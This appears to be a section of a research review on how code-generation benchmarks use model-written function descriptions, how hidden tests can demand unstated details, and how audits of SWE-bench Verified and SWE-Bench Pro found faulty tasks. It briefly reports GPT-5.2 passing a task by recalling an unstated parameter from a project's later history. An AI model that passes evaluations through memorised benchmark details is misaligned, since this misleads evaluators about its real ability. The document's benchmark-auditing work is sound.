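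### When code is good evidence of the requirement

Most code does most of what its developers need. Even for the faulty methods that Zhao and colleagues studied, about 94% of the model-written tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the fixed one. An accurate description of a faulty function may therefore match what the developer needed for all but a few inputs.

Code can also be more precise than the original request. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a function to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one 2 or remove both. If a function has kept one 2 for years and its users are satisfied, its code is better evidence of what they need than the ambiguous request.

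Unintended behavior can even become a requirement after long use. If other programs had come to rely on the 83-character titles from `shorten`, correcting the length might break them, and the developer might now reject the correction. In that case, W would have changed to include the reference code.

Wang and colleagues found some support for relying on correct code. When the solutions were correct, 23% of the specifications written from code alone passed verification, compared with 18% of those written from the code and problem statement together and 9% of those written from the problem statement and the function's signature. These differences partly reflect how easy the specifications were to prove. In one case, the code-only specification repeated the formula in the code and passed immediately. Another specification for the same problem followed the problem statement's step-by-step definition,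 which may have been more faithful, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

A benchmark can also aim only to test whether a model can implement the behavior in a description. The literal comment on `shorten` is fine for that purpose. The bug matters only if people take the score as a measure of how well the model meets developers' needs.

Trusting the code is most reasonable for mature, widely used functions, such as those in the popular projects that REPOCOD draws on. It is less reasonable for EvoCodeBench's projects, which were less than six months old, so users had had little time to find bugs.

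## Comparisons of model-written and human-written descriptions

EvoCodeBench provides the most direct comparison of model-written and human-written function descriptions. Li and colleagues hired developers to describe the benchmark's 275 functions, then had other developers compare these descriptions with GPT-4's.

### EvoCodeBench's human evaluation

Five developers wrote the human descriptions, and five others judged them against GPT-4's. All ten had at least three years of Python experience. For each function, the judges saw the code and the two descriptions, with the descriptions in random order, and either picked the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4's description won 30 times, tied 236 times and lost 9 times.

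Li and colleagues add wins and ties and report that GPT-4's descriptions were comparable to human ones for 96.7% of functions. The same sum for the human descriptions is 89.1%. GPT-4 was also far faster and cheaper.

When GPT-4's descriptions lost to human-written ones, it was mainly because they left out necessary details, such as hyper-parameters (settings chosen before training a machine-learning model). Such details matter in this benchmark because 120 of its 275 functions belong to a scientific category that includes machine learning.

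GPT-4 lost nine comparisons, too few to estimate its loss rate precisely. The observed rate is 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 6%, and the real uncertainty is larger because so many of the functions come from the same two projects. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4's descriptions were better than the human-written ones. GPT-4 won 30 of the 39 comparisons that had a winner, which would be very unlikely if the two sets of descriptions were equally good.

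However, 86% of the comparisons were ties. Judges were instructed to choose a tie if they thought both descriptions were good, so two descriptions could tie even if only one included a default value. The form had no option for two bad descriptions.

The judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Because there were so many ties, two judges answering at random in the same proportions would agree about 75% of the time, so a kappa of 0.9 means the judges agreed on roughly 97% of functions.

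That agreement is high for this kind of judgment. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) examined an older collection of ratings by 226 developers and found agreement of only about 0.2 on whether a summary's content was adequate. It used a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is also perfect. With clear guidelines, the paper's own nine judges reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. EvoCodeBench's judges probably agreed more easily because they could call a tie instead of choosing between two acceptable descriptions.

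### What the judges compared

The judges' form began "Based on the code, please choose which requirement is better". Its two criteria were completeness, meaning that the description covers the code's main purpose and necessary details, and clarity. Neither the judges nor the people who wrote the human descriptions had written the functions, so they were all working from finished code.

If the benchmark had included the shipping function with `total > 100`, GPT-4 would probably have written that it returns True for totals above 100, and so would a hired developer. A judge comparing both descriptions with the code would have found them complete and clear, and chosen a tie. Yet both would have misstated the shop's requirement, which was to include orders of exactly 100 euros.

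If the hired developer had known the requirement and written "100 or more", the judge would probably have preferred GPT-4's version, because it matched the code. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's descriptions match the code, but it doesn't test whether they match the requirement.

The human descriptions were also fairly quick work. GPT-4 might have lost more often against slower, double-checked ones like DevEval's.

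Judges can also miss errors in a text even with the code in front of them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions with model-written assertions, which are lines of code that check a function's result. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct, assuming the function was. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

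Plain-language explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Assertions are harder to read than function comments, so EvoCodeBench's judges were probably more accurate. Still, some of the 236 ties may include false statements that the judges didn't notice.

### One vague description in 50 failures

Li and colleagues also examined 50 programs that failed the tests, all written by GPT-4 as the solver model. They attributed 29 failures to errors in the program's logic, 20 to missing context (such as functions defined in other files), and one to a vague description.

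This suggests that vague descriptions were not the main reason GPT-4 solved only 57 of the 275 tasks on its first attempt in this setting, where it could see the rest of the file. But one case in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and the categories can overlap. For example, GPT-4 invented an attribute to hold the cache directories in `_cleanup_cache`. Li and colleagues attributed this to missing context, but a description that named the right directories could also have prevented it.

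A logic error can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable guess about something the description left open. GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions it was given, which may have made them easier for it to interpret than for another model.

The check also covered only failed programs. If a description presents a bug as intended behavior and the hidden tests require that behavior, a solver that follows the description passes, so the 50 failures would not include such cases, however common they were in the benchmark.

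### Comparisons with developers' own comments

A comment by the function's developer is a better standard, because the developer may have known things the code doesn't show. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) compares developers' comments on 4,985 Java methods with comments by six language models. The models wrote one sentence per method, to match the single sentence taken from each developer's comment.

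Human raters scored the comments for naturalness, consistency with the code and usefulness. Developers' comments averaged 3.48, lower than those from any of the six language models, and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 4.03. A classifier trained to detect comments that don't match their code flagged 15% of the developers' comments and 0.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's.

Many of the flagged comments were probably out of date, since developers often change code without updating the comment. The classifier was trained on such cases. But a mismatch can also mean that the code is wrong. In the queue example from the previous section, the developer correctly wrote that the method notifies nearby devices, but the faulty code didn't send the notification. A good classifier would flag that comment, while a comment written from the faulty code would pass. A low mismatch rate is therefore a strength if the code is right,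 but it can conceal errors in the code.

Results for newer models are more mixed. *Context Matters* (Petrachini, de França and Araújo, 2026) compared model-written and developer-written docstrings for 6,932 methods from 12 mature Python projects. Three inexpensive models wrote docstrings under five conditions, which differed in how much surrounding code and documentation the models were given. The median length was 94 characters for the developers' docstrings and 586 for the models' when they were given only the function. The models' median was slightly higher when they were also given the surrounding code.

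Claude Sonnet 4.6 then ranked three docstrings for each of 1,000 sampled functions per model: the developer's, one the model wrote with the surrounding documentation available, and one the model wrote without it.

| Writer model | Median length from the function alone | How often the judge ranked the developer's docstring first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 312 characters | 8–10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 586 characters | 52–53% |
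| DeepSeek v3.2 | 1,029 characters | 42–47% |

A judge ranking at random would have put the developer's docstring first a third of the time. The actual judge put it first more often than that against two of the models and much less often against Gemini, whose docstrings were the shortest of the three models'.

The extra text was sometimes useful information and sometimes guesswork. For example, one function in the `requests` library returns the text encoding that a web response appears to use. In the docstring, the developer wrote only that the chardet library provides it. When given the surrounding documentation, DeepSeek added that the function is a fallback for when the encoding is unknown, which another part of the file confirms. Without that documentation, it added advice about large responses and memory use that the code didn't support. The judge ranked the version written with the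 documentation first and the version written without it last.

Developers' docstrings did better when they were longer. Their median length was about 160 characters in the cases where they beat GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 94 overall. This may help explain why developers did worse in the Java comparison, which used only the first sentence of their comments. That comparison also drew on a much wider range of projects, some with as few as 20 stars.

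Petrachini and colleagues treat the developers' docstrings as a stand-in for the developers' intent, but they instructed the judge to use the function's body as its main evidence and to penalize claims that the code didn't support. Under that rule, a docstring that correctly stated a requirement the code didn't meet would lose marks, as it would have in EvoCodeBench.

The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Two of the researchers ranked 20 sets of docstrings themselves, and their full rankings agreed with each other less (0.11) than with the judge's (0.33 and 0.41). All three figures are low, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences, though probably not about Gemini's large lead.

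### Why word overlap is weak evidence of meaning

Many researchers avoid the cost of human judges by measuring how closely a model's comment resembles the developer's. BLEU, a common measure from machine translation, counts how many of the single words and runs of two, three and four words in the model's comment also appear in the developer's comment. It lowers the score if the model's comment is shorter than the developer's.

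Suppose the developer's comment on the shipping function is "Returns True if the order total is at least 100". Two models describe it differently:

| Model's comment | Same meaning as the developer's? | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns True if the order total is over 100" | No | 67 |
| "Checks whether an order costs 100 euros or more" | Yes | 0 |

The first comment gets the boundary wrong but shares eight of its nine words with the reference. The second is correct but shares only the words "order" and "100" with the reference, and no two-word sequence.

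BLEU scores can also disagree with human ratings when the comments are real. In the Java comparison, ranking the models by BLEU gave nearly the reverse of their order by human rating. SIT, an older specialized model, had a BLEU score of 22.5 and an average human rating of 3.36. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest BLEU score, 11.2, and the highest human rating.

SIT was trained on comments from the same collection, so its descriptions used similar vocabulary. GPT-4 Turbo used more varied words and longer sentences, which lowers its BLEU score even when the meaning is right.

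Newer measures such as BERTScore handle paraphrases better because they convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare those. But *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) points out that both older and newer measures compare the generated comment only with the reference text, not with the code. If the developer's comment is vague or out of date, a generated comment that repeats its faults gets a high score.

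A model can also raise its similarity scores by copying a project's style. When Gemini could see neighboring docstrings, its own became noticeably more similar to the developers', but the judge's preference for them rose less. Petrachini and colleagues think Gemini had adopted the conventions of the surrounding documentation, which made its docstrings look more like the developers' without making them more informative to the same degree.

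A language model can avoid some of these problems when judging comments because it can read the code. Crupi and colleagues tested five models as judges of summaries and found that GPT-4-turbo was the best, agreeing moderately with people. It was worse at judging code, and accepted about half of the wrong programs as correct. Current models are much stronger, but like human judges, they can only check a description against the information they receive.

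### Requirements and test intentions

Two other studies had models recover text closer to a requirement than a function comment is. Their numbers therefore don't apply directly to function comments, but both studies had the same difficulty finding out what the developers had wanted.

Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, set out to build a dataset that paired requirements with code. They had GPT-5.4-mini write 188 requirements for two programs, a ride-hailing website built by students and the desktop version of the messaging app Mattermost. PhD students with experience in requirements engineering then checked the requirements, using code excerpts that another part of the system had selected.

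The model was good at describing what the programs did. The evaluators found implementations for all but seven (6%) of the 114 requirements that it presented as implemented. Six of the seven came from the student project, perhaps because its code was less orderly.

When Korn and colleagues asked the model for requirements that the program didn't meet, it wrote 41, but the evaluators decided that the program already met most of them. The paper's introduction gives the share as 73.8%, but its results table implies 38 of the 41 (93%). The model saw only parts of the code at a time, so it may have proposed sensible features without knowing that they existed elsewhere. Even so, it rarely named a plausible need that the code didn't meet, and a writer model would have to do that to notice a missing feature.

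Korn and colleagues also checked the wording of 155 requirements that were supposed to be well written. In 38 of them (25%), they found "smells", which are signs of possible problems, such as an ambiguous phrase or several requirements packed into one sentence. For example, one requirement was that a notification "is shown silently" if the user has configured a sound, but it was unclear whether this happens every time or only once, right after the user picks the sound.

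Smells are not confirmed defects, and the first and second evaluators agreed only weakly about them (kappa 0.21). Two of the researchers had to write shared rules and settle the disputed cases. Korn and colleagues had expected one human checker to be enough, but they concluded that generating such datasets still requires human supervision, with more than one person checking the quality.

They didn't compare the generated requirements with any the developers had started from. Their 6% therefore measures how often the model described something that wasn't in the code, and a requirement that accurately described a bug would have counted as implemented.

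*Generating Project-Specific Test Cases with Requirement Validation Intention* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses test intentions, which state what a test should check and what result it should expect. Open-source projects rarely record these, so Qi and colleagues used a model, o1-mini, to infer them for 2,536 existing tests. Six experienced developers wrote intentions for another set of 86, "based only on the code implementation".

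Their tool, IntentionTest, then wrote a new test from each intention. To see whether the new test served the same purpose as the developers' original, they planted small faults in the code and measured the overlap between the faults each test caught. An overlap of 100% means the two tests caught exactly the same faults.

| Intentions written by | Overlap without an intention | Overlap with an intention |
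|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 58% | 73% |
| Developers | 59% | 86% |

The human-written intentions appear to help more, but the two sets are not matched test by test, and the human-written set covers only 40 methods. The result also depends on the measure, since tests based on the model's intentions ran exactly the same lines of code as the original tests 88% of the time, compared with 70% for tests based on human-written intentions.

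People or models wrote both kinds of intention after reading finished code. The model proposed its intentions without seeing the tests, and a second step matched them to existing tests and discarded any without a clear match. This filtering makes the remaining intentions more realistic, because each one matches something a developer chose to test. It also removes many of the cases where the model misjudged what the developers cared about, so the study can't show how common those cases are. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written intentions may differ from what developers would write.

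### Authors as judges

No published study appears to have asked developers whether a model's descriptions of their functions matched what they had meant the code to do. Students, researchers or hired developers usually rate the descriptions instead. For example, one study in the review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) used 15 evaluators, ranging from undergraduates to PhD students or holders. Crupi and colleagues included summaries by the original developers of 198 functions, but nine people who had not written the code rated them.

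People outside a project may not know enough to judge descriptions of it. *RepoSummary* (2025) uses GPT-5 and Claude 4 to check generated project documentation against human-written manuals. Two authors repeated the check by hand for two projects but left out a third, which controls drones, because neither knew aerospace and the code was hard to follow.

*Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024) describes a method in which a model rates summaries while playing several roles, including the code's author. Playing a role may change what the model focuses on, but it can't give the model the author's knowledge of why the code exists.

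Asking the developers who wrote the code would also have problems, because they may have forgotten their reasons or may read the code and assume that it does what they wanted. Their answers would be more reliable if they had written down what they needed beforehand. Some companies have such records. Qi and colleagues found that developers at one company with more than 10,000 developers wrote 19% of unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) and 68% of system tests from formal descriptions of what to check. Researchers could compare a model's descriptions with these formal descriptions if the companies allowed it.

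## When hidden tests require what the description leaves out

When developers fix a bug or add a feature, they usually write tests for that change. The tests may call a new function by the name the developers picked, or compare an error message with their exact wording. This causes no trouble inside the project, because the developers know their own code. In a benchmark, the solver model works from a description instead. If the description leaves out the name or the wording, a solver can meet every requirement in the description and still fail the tests.

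Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls this a specification-oracle gap. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behavior is correct, which in a benchmark means the hidden tests. There is a gap when some programs satisfy the description but fail the tests, and so are in D but not in T. Researchers sometimes assume that this doesn't happen. *TestJack* (2026), for example, looks for faulty programs that pass the tests, and assumes that the tests check only part of what the description requires.

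Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks whose descriptions are issues or long specifications, so it applies only partly to function comments.

### How correct programs fail

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user opened an issue asking for pylint's class diagrams to show the data types that programmers write in their code. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue. As OpenAI points out, a solver can add the types to the diagrams correctly without creating a function with that name. The test file then fails with an import error before any of its tests run.

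*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example in which the description leaves out a value instead of a name. In the web framework Django, a form field for dates crashed if someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The only change requested in the issue is that the field stop crashing, but the hidden test requires it to return the text "0-0-0". A program that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would be a reasonable fix but would fail the test.

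Benchmark builders have good reason to keep tests secret. *Relic* (2026) accepts hidden test cases but not hidden requirements. If a description asks for a program that reads all valid JSON files, a test can use a JSON file the solver has never seen. But if the description asks for JSON and CSV support and the tests also require YAML, the solver can't know to support it. A description that asks for an error log also doesn't justify a test that accepts only one exact line of text.

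### Missing requirements and overly strict tests

A solver fails in both the YAML and the error log examples, but possibly for different reasons. One way to tell is to ask whether the developers would have accepted its program. If they needed YAML, they would have rejected a program that couldn't read it, so the description left out a requirement. If any clear log entry would have satisfied them, the description was adequate and the test was too strict.

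The description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy appears to leave out requirements. The developers resolved three issues with the same function in one change, and their tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description contains only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem described, then failed the tests for the other two. The pylint task is closer to an overly strict test, since users who wanted better diagrams had no reason to care what the function was called.

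When a test checks functionality missing from the description, as in the SymPy task, it isn't always clear whether the test or the description is at fault. In February 2026, OpenAI called such tests "wide tests". By July it was calling the same category "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the description.

Benchmark builders can add the missing details to the description or change the tests so that they don't require them, but both approaches have drawbacks. Adding `get_annotation` to the description would make the pylint task fair, but it would also give away part of the design. Enough additions of this kind produce a description that no user would write. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* criticizes one SWE-Bench Pro task for this reason, as its instructions run to about 6,000 characters and contain about 39 code symbols. *Senior SWE-Bench* uses shorter, more natural requests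 and has an agent (a model that can take actions such as running programs) write tests that adapt to each submitted solution. This avoids penalizing a solver for choosing a different name, but the score then depends on how well the agent writes tests.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. In July, it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which is a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

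| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six software engineers per task | Investigator agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task |
| Tasks with serious faults | At least 59.4% of those reviewed (82 tasks) | 200 by the agent review, 249 by the engineers |
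| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and unfair tests are one reason a model might struggle. Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 had tests that enforced particular implementation details, 26 had tests for functionality the description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems.

The SWE-Bench Pro audit sorted faults into four main categories. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are specification-oracle gaps. The third is a misleading prompt, which points the solver toward the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests. The fourth is low test coverage, which instead lets incomplete solutions pass. The engineers selected low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The 27% and 34% figures therefore include some tasks that are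 too easy to pass.

This helps explain why models do so well on a benchmark with so many faulty tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 of the 731 tasks are faulty, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that the tests didn't catch. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated detail.

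OpenAI found evidence that GPT-5.2 drew on remembered details in the earlier benchmark. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added it around version 4.1. Tasks like this favor models that have seen the project's later history.

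OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong forum post *swe bench pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Part of the difference from OpenAI's figures may come from definitions, since a faulty task isn't always unsolvable.

### Using models to find overly strict tests

Expert review is expensive to repeat for every new benchmark, so Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could do it. They call a test overspecified if it checks a detail that the description leaves open. Their judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, imagine several competent developers who know the project and have read the description, but haven't seen the tests or the original solution. Each developer writes a correct solution. The judges have to decide whether every one of these solutions would pass,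 and score the task from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | The behavior in the description, almost word for word |
| 2 | Also details that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as an exact message or order |
| 4 | How the solution was written, such as a private function or an unmentioned new name |

The judges see the description and the tests, but not the rest of the project or the developers' solution. The task's final score is the lower of the two judges' scores, and a final score of 3 or 4 flags the task as overspecified.

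Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on tasks that people had already assessed. The overspecified examples were 112 tasks that OpenAI's annotators had rejected when building SWE-bench Verified and 75 tasks that a later project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, had repaired. The fair examples were 157 tasks that annotators had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 leaderboard entries had solved, in varied ways. Aggarwal and Hu developed their prompt on 40% of the tasks. On the rest, the judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the fair ones. Requiring the judges to agree prevented many false alarms, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the fair tasks.

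In all four false alarms, the judges had found a real choice that the tests restricted, such as the order of a list, but nearly all the top entries happened to make the choice the tests expected.

The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If the measured error rates applied to all of SWE-bench Verified, missed tasks and false alarms would roughly cancel out, leaving the true share at about 23%. However, those rates were measured on clear cases, and the judges agreed with each other less on the full benchmarks (kappa of about 0.6, compared with 0.82), probably because many ordinary tasks are borderline. The SWE-Bench Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no known fair tasks from that benchmark with which to measure false alarms.

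On average, the top 30 entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 solved. These results are consistent with strict tests rejecting correct programs, but the judges could instead be flagging tasks that are hard for other reasons.

### Loosening the tests

To distinguish between these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests for flagged tasks to accept other reasonable solutions. They then reran code changes (patches) that the top 30 entries had submitted. They used only the 2,186 patches, for 108 tasks, that had failed the tests for the new behavior without breaking anything else.

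Claude could decline to rewrite tests it judged fair, and did so for 15 tasks. Each rewritten set of tests had to fail on the unrepaired project and pass on both the developers' solution and the patches that had passed the original tests. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the new ones.

That figure alone doesn't prove much, because loosening any test is likely to let more programs through, including wrong ones. For example, if a fair test for a sorting function checks both ordinary and empty lists, removing the check for empty lists will let programs that crash on them pass. Aggarwal and Hu therefore needed to know how many patches would pass if they loosened fair tests.

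They had Claude loosen one requirement in the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged. This time, 29% of the failed patches passed. They also tried a third set of instructions, which didn't include the judges' findings and let Claude decide whether to change anything:

| Tasks | Claude's instructions | Failed patches | Share that passed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen what the judges identified, or decline | 2,186 | 61% |
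| Flagged | Loosen the tests if necessary, without the judges' findings | 2,186 | 49% |
| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement, even though the tests are fair | 417 | 29% |
| Not flagged | Loosen the tests if necessary, without the judges' findings | 417 | 0% |

The gap between 61% and 29% is evidence that the flagged tests were stricter. But the difference isn't the share of patches that were correct, because five tasks account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed in the forced comparison. Among the other 74 tasks, only 8% of patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches from the five tasks and found that in four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related case, so rejecting them was correct.

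Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. For example, Claude rewrote one pylint test to accept any absolute file path containing the word "pylint". Correct solutions would pass, but so would one that used `/tmp/pylint`, although nothing in the issue justifies that path. Claude was also one of the two judges, so its decision to leave all the unflagged tests alone is not fully independent of the judges' decision not to flag them.

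If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit. Tests that are too weak inflate scores instead. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 entries. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The same benchmark can therefore reject many correct programs and accept many wrong ones, and its overall score doesn't show how far the two errors offset each other.

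### Unstated names in model-written specifications

Ding's study is more relevant to model-written descriptions. Its main benchmark, SWE-Milestone (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has 98 tasks from seven projects in five programming languages. Each task, or milestone, combines related commits into one larger development goal. An agent writes a specification from the developers' changes and then adjusts it to fit the tests. The solver completes a series of milestones, building on its own earlier code.

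Ding wrote a program that examines the tests without running them and lists each name, file path and fixed value they depend on. It then classifies each one by whether the specification states it or a solver could infer it. On examples set aside for evaluation, 89.2% of the dependencies it flagged were real problems (its precision), and it found 92.9% of the real problems (its recall).

In 25 of the 98 milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the specification didn't state and a solver couldn't infer. The agent that wrote the specifications left these out even though it had access to the developers' changes, where the names appear.

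Ding also looked at 35 published runs of the benchmark. Build units, which are groups of code that compile together, failed in 80.6% of runs if their tests depended on an unstated name or path, while comparable units without such a dependency failed in 48.4%. Units with many new names tend to involve harder work, which could explain part of the difference. In a more direct check, Ding started from the developers' own code and withheld a single hidden name. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. One missing name can therefore make every test in the unit fail, however good the rest of the solver's code is.

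Despite this, removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of the agents. This makes sense if most agents miss the same unstated names and lose credit on the same tasks, so a ranking can be fairly reliable even when the scores are too low. The affected tests did change scores within individual projects, where they favored agents that reproduced the original developers' names. Aggarwal and Hu's larger changes in rank don't necessarily contradict the stable ranking found here, because they are an upper limit for a different benchmark, and entries near the top of a leaderboard are often only a few tasks apart.

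Ding then applied the audit to four more benchmarks. Hidden tests required details missing from the description in a third or more of the tasks when the specifications were release notes or model-written summaries, but in almost none when builders had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Four benchmarks are too few to establish the cause, and Ding says only that the frequency "appears to follow construction". But it is plausible that construction explains the difference, because a summary is supposed to leave out details, and its writer may not know which ones the tests check.

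Screening may catch missing names, paths and values more reliably than unspecified behavior. People screened every task in SWE-bench Verified, yet Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23% of them. The judges looked for any behavior that the description left open, while Ding's audit checks for specific names, paths and values. Someone comparing a description with its tests can notice a missing function name fairly easily, but it is harder to notice that another reasonable solution would return something different for an unusual input.

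### Gaps in function comments

A function-level task avoids some of these problems because the signature gives the function's name, so the tests can find it. If the pylint task had supplied the signature of `get_annotation` and asked for the body, the import would have worked. Ding's figure of 25 in 98 milestones is specifically about names and paths, so it probably overstates how often function-level tasks are affected.

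SWE-Bench Pro provides some support for this. Its descriptions include fields for requirements and interfaces, which often state names, signatures and messages. Aggarwal and Hu's judges identified 78% of the known overspecified tasks in this benchmark and 97% of those in the original SWE-bench. Aggarwal and Hu attribute the difference to these fields, because with them more of what the tests check counts as specified. But stating the names doesn't remove the problem, since these SWE-Bench Pro tasks were overspecified even with the fields.

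A function's signature doesn't fully specify its behavior. For example, an invented function might have the signature `def load_settings(path)` and the comment "Reads the settings file and raises an error if it is missing." If the project's code raises its own `ConfigError`, a hidden test may require exactly that error. A solution that raises Python's standard `FileNotFoundError` would then follow the comment but fail the test. The solver can't find the required error in the signature, because Python signatures don't list errors.

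Unlike the users who write issues, the writer model is given the reference code, so in the Django example it could mention that the function returns "0-0-0". Whether it does so depends largely on the prompt. Code2Bench's prompt asks for such details, but EvoCodeBench's doesn't.

A benchmark with a few tests of a function's main behavior lets solvers handle unusual inputs in different ways. Code2Bench has roughly 500 tests per task, which leaves much less freedom because the tests can require whatever the reference code happens to return for an unusual input, such as an empty list. More thorough tests catch more wrong programs, but the description then has to cover more details.

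Nobody appears to have measured how often tests in benchmarks built from function comments require details that the description omits. Li and colleagues checked 50 failures in EvoCodeBench, but they weren't looking specifically for this problem. Aggarwal and Hu's method would be easy to adapt, since the judges need only the signature, the comment and the tests to assess whether every reasonable version of the function would pass.

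## How the wording of a description changes benchmark scores

Researchers can measure how much a description affects scores by changing only its text and keeping the task's code and tests the same. Most of these experiments use descriptions that people wrote or that researchers used a model to make worse, so they measure how sensitive scores are to wording, not how good ordinary model-written descriptions are.

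### Removing docstrings from real classes

Rahman and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, three versions of each of their 400 Python classes. One version had full docstrings for the class and all its methods, including parameter types and return values. Another had docstrings for only some of these parts, and the third had only signatures. The tool Pynguin generated the tests. The pass rate is the share of a class's tests that the model's code passes, which is more lenient than Pass@1.

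The models passed 25–34% of the tests, compared with 84–89% on the invented classes of ClassEval. Documentation made little difference. Full docstrings raised the pass rate by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points over no docstrings, and by 0.2 to 2.7 points over partial ones. Only two of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant, both between full and partial docstrings. In 87% of cases, a model passed as many of a class's tests without docstrings as with full ones. In the rest, full docstrings helped 235 times and hurt 113 times.

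Docstrings didn't change the types of errors either. Across all the experiments, the most common was AttributeError (44%), which usually means the code used an attribute or method that an object doesn't have. TypeErrors made up 22%, and failed checks on results 19%.

Errors did change when Rahman and colleagues added the code of two similar classes to the prompt. The change was significant for three models, in each case with partial docstrings. For these models, AttributeErrors fell from 639 to 579 and failed checks fell from 233 to 190. Import errors rose from 2 to 7, probably because the models copied references to libraries that the new class couldn't use. With partial docstrings, the examples raised the pass rate of five models by 4 to 7 points, more than completing the docstrings did.

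One of the classes, `SubdomainMiddleware`, shows why docstrings may have added so little. The docstring of its main method describes adding a `subdomain` attribute to a web request, and a solver model could guess most of that from the class's name. The docstring omits that the code also sets the attribute to None and logs a warning if the request's address belongs to another domain. A model writing a description from the code might well include those details, so this experiment doesn't show that model-written descriptions have little effect.

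### Adding flaws to short descriptions

Wording matters much more in benchmarks where a short description is almost all the solver has. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, used HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners. They had GPT-4 rewrite each description in three ways: leaving out something essential, making it ambiguous, or adding a contradiction. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten descriptions, and the team corrected those that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended flaw. Seven models then attempted the tasks. Their average Pass@1 scores were:

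| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 42% |
| Incomplete | 45% | 24% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 26% |
| Contradictory | 7% | 17% |

One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When the description left out the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that took the area of the base as an input. That is a reasonable way to calculate the volume of a prism, but the tests supply the triangle's measurements.

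Low scores on contradictory descriptions are weak evidence about a model's coding skill, because a program can't follow two conflicting instructions. On HumanEval, 95% of the programs GPT-4 wrote from these descriptions ran without errors, but only 7% passed the tests.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a description as ambiguous only if two plausible readings would produce different results for at least one input. For example, "return the unique elements in it" is ambiguous if "it" could mean the original list or a sorted copy. The paper's benchmark, Orchid, has 1,304 tasks from HumanEval and from BigCodeBench, whose tasks make heavy use of software libraries. DeepSeek-V3 wrote four ambiguous versions of each description, and experts checked the versions for 328 tasks. Six models wrote five programs for every version.

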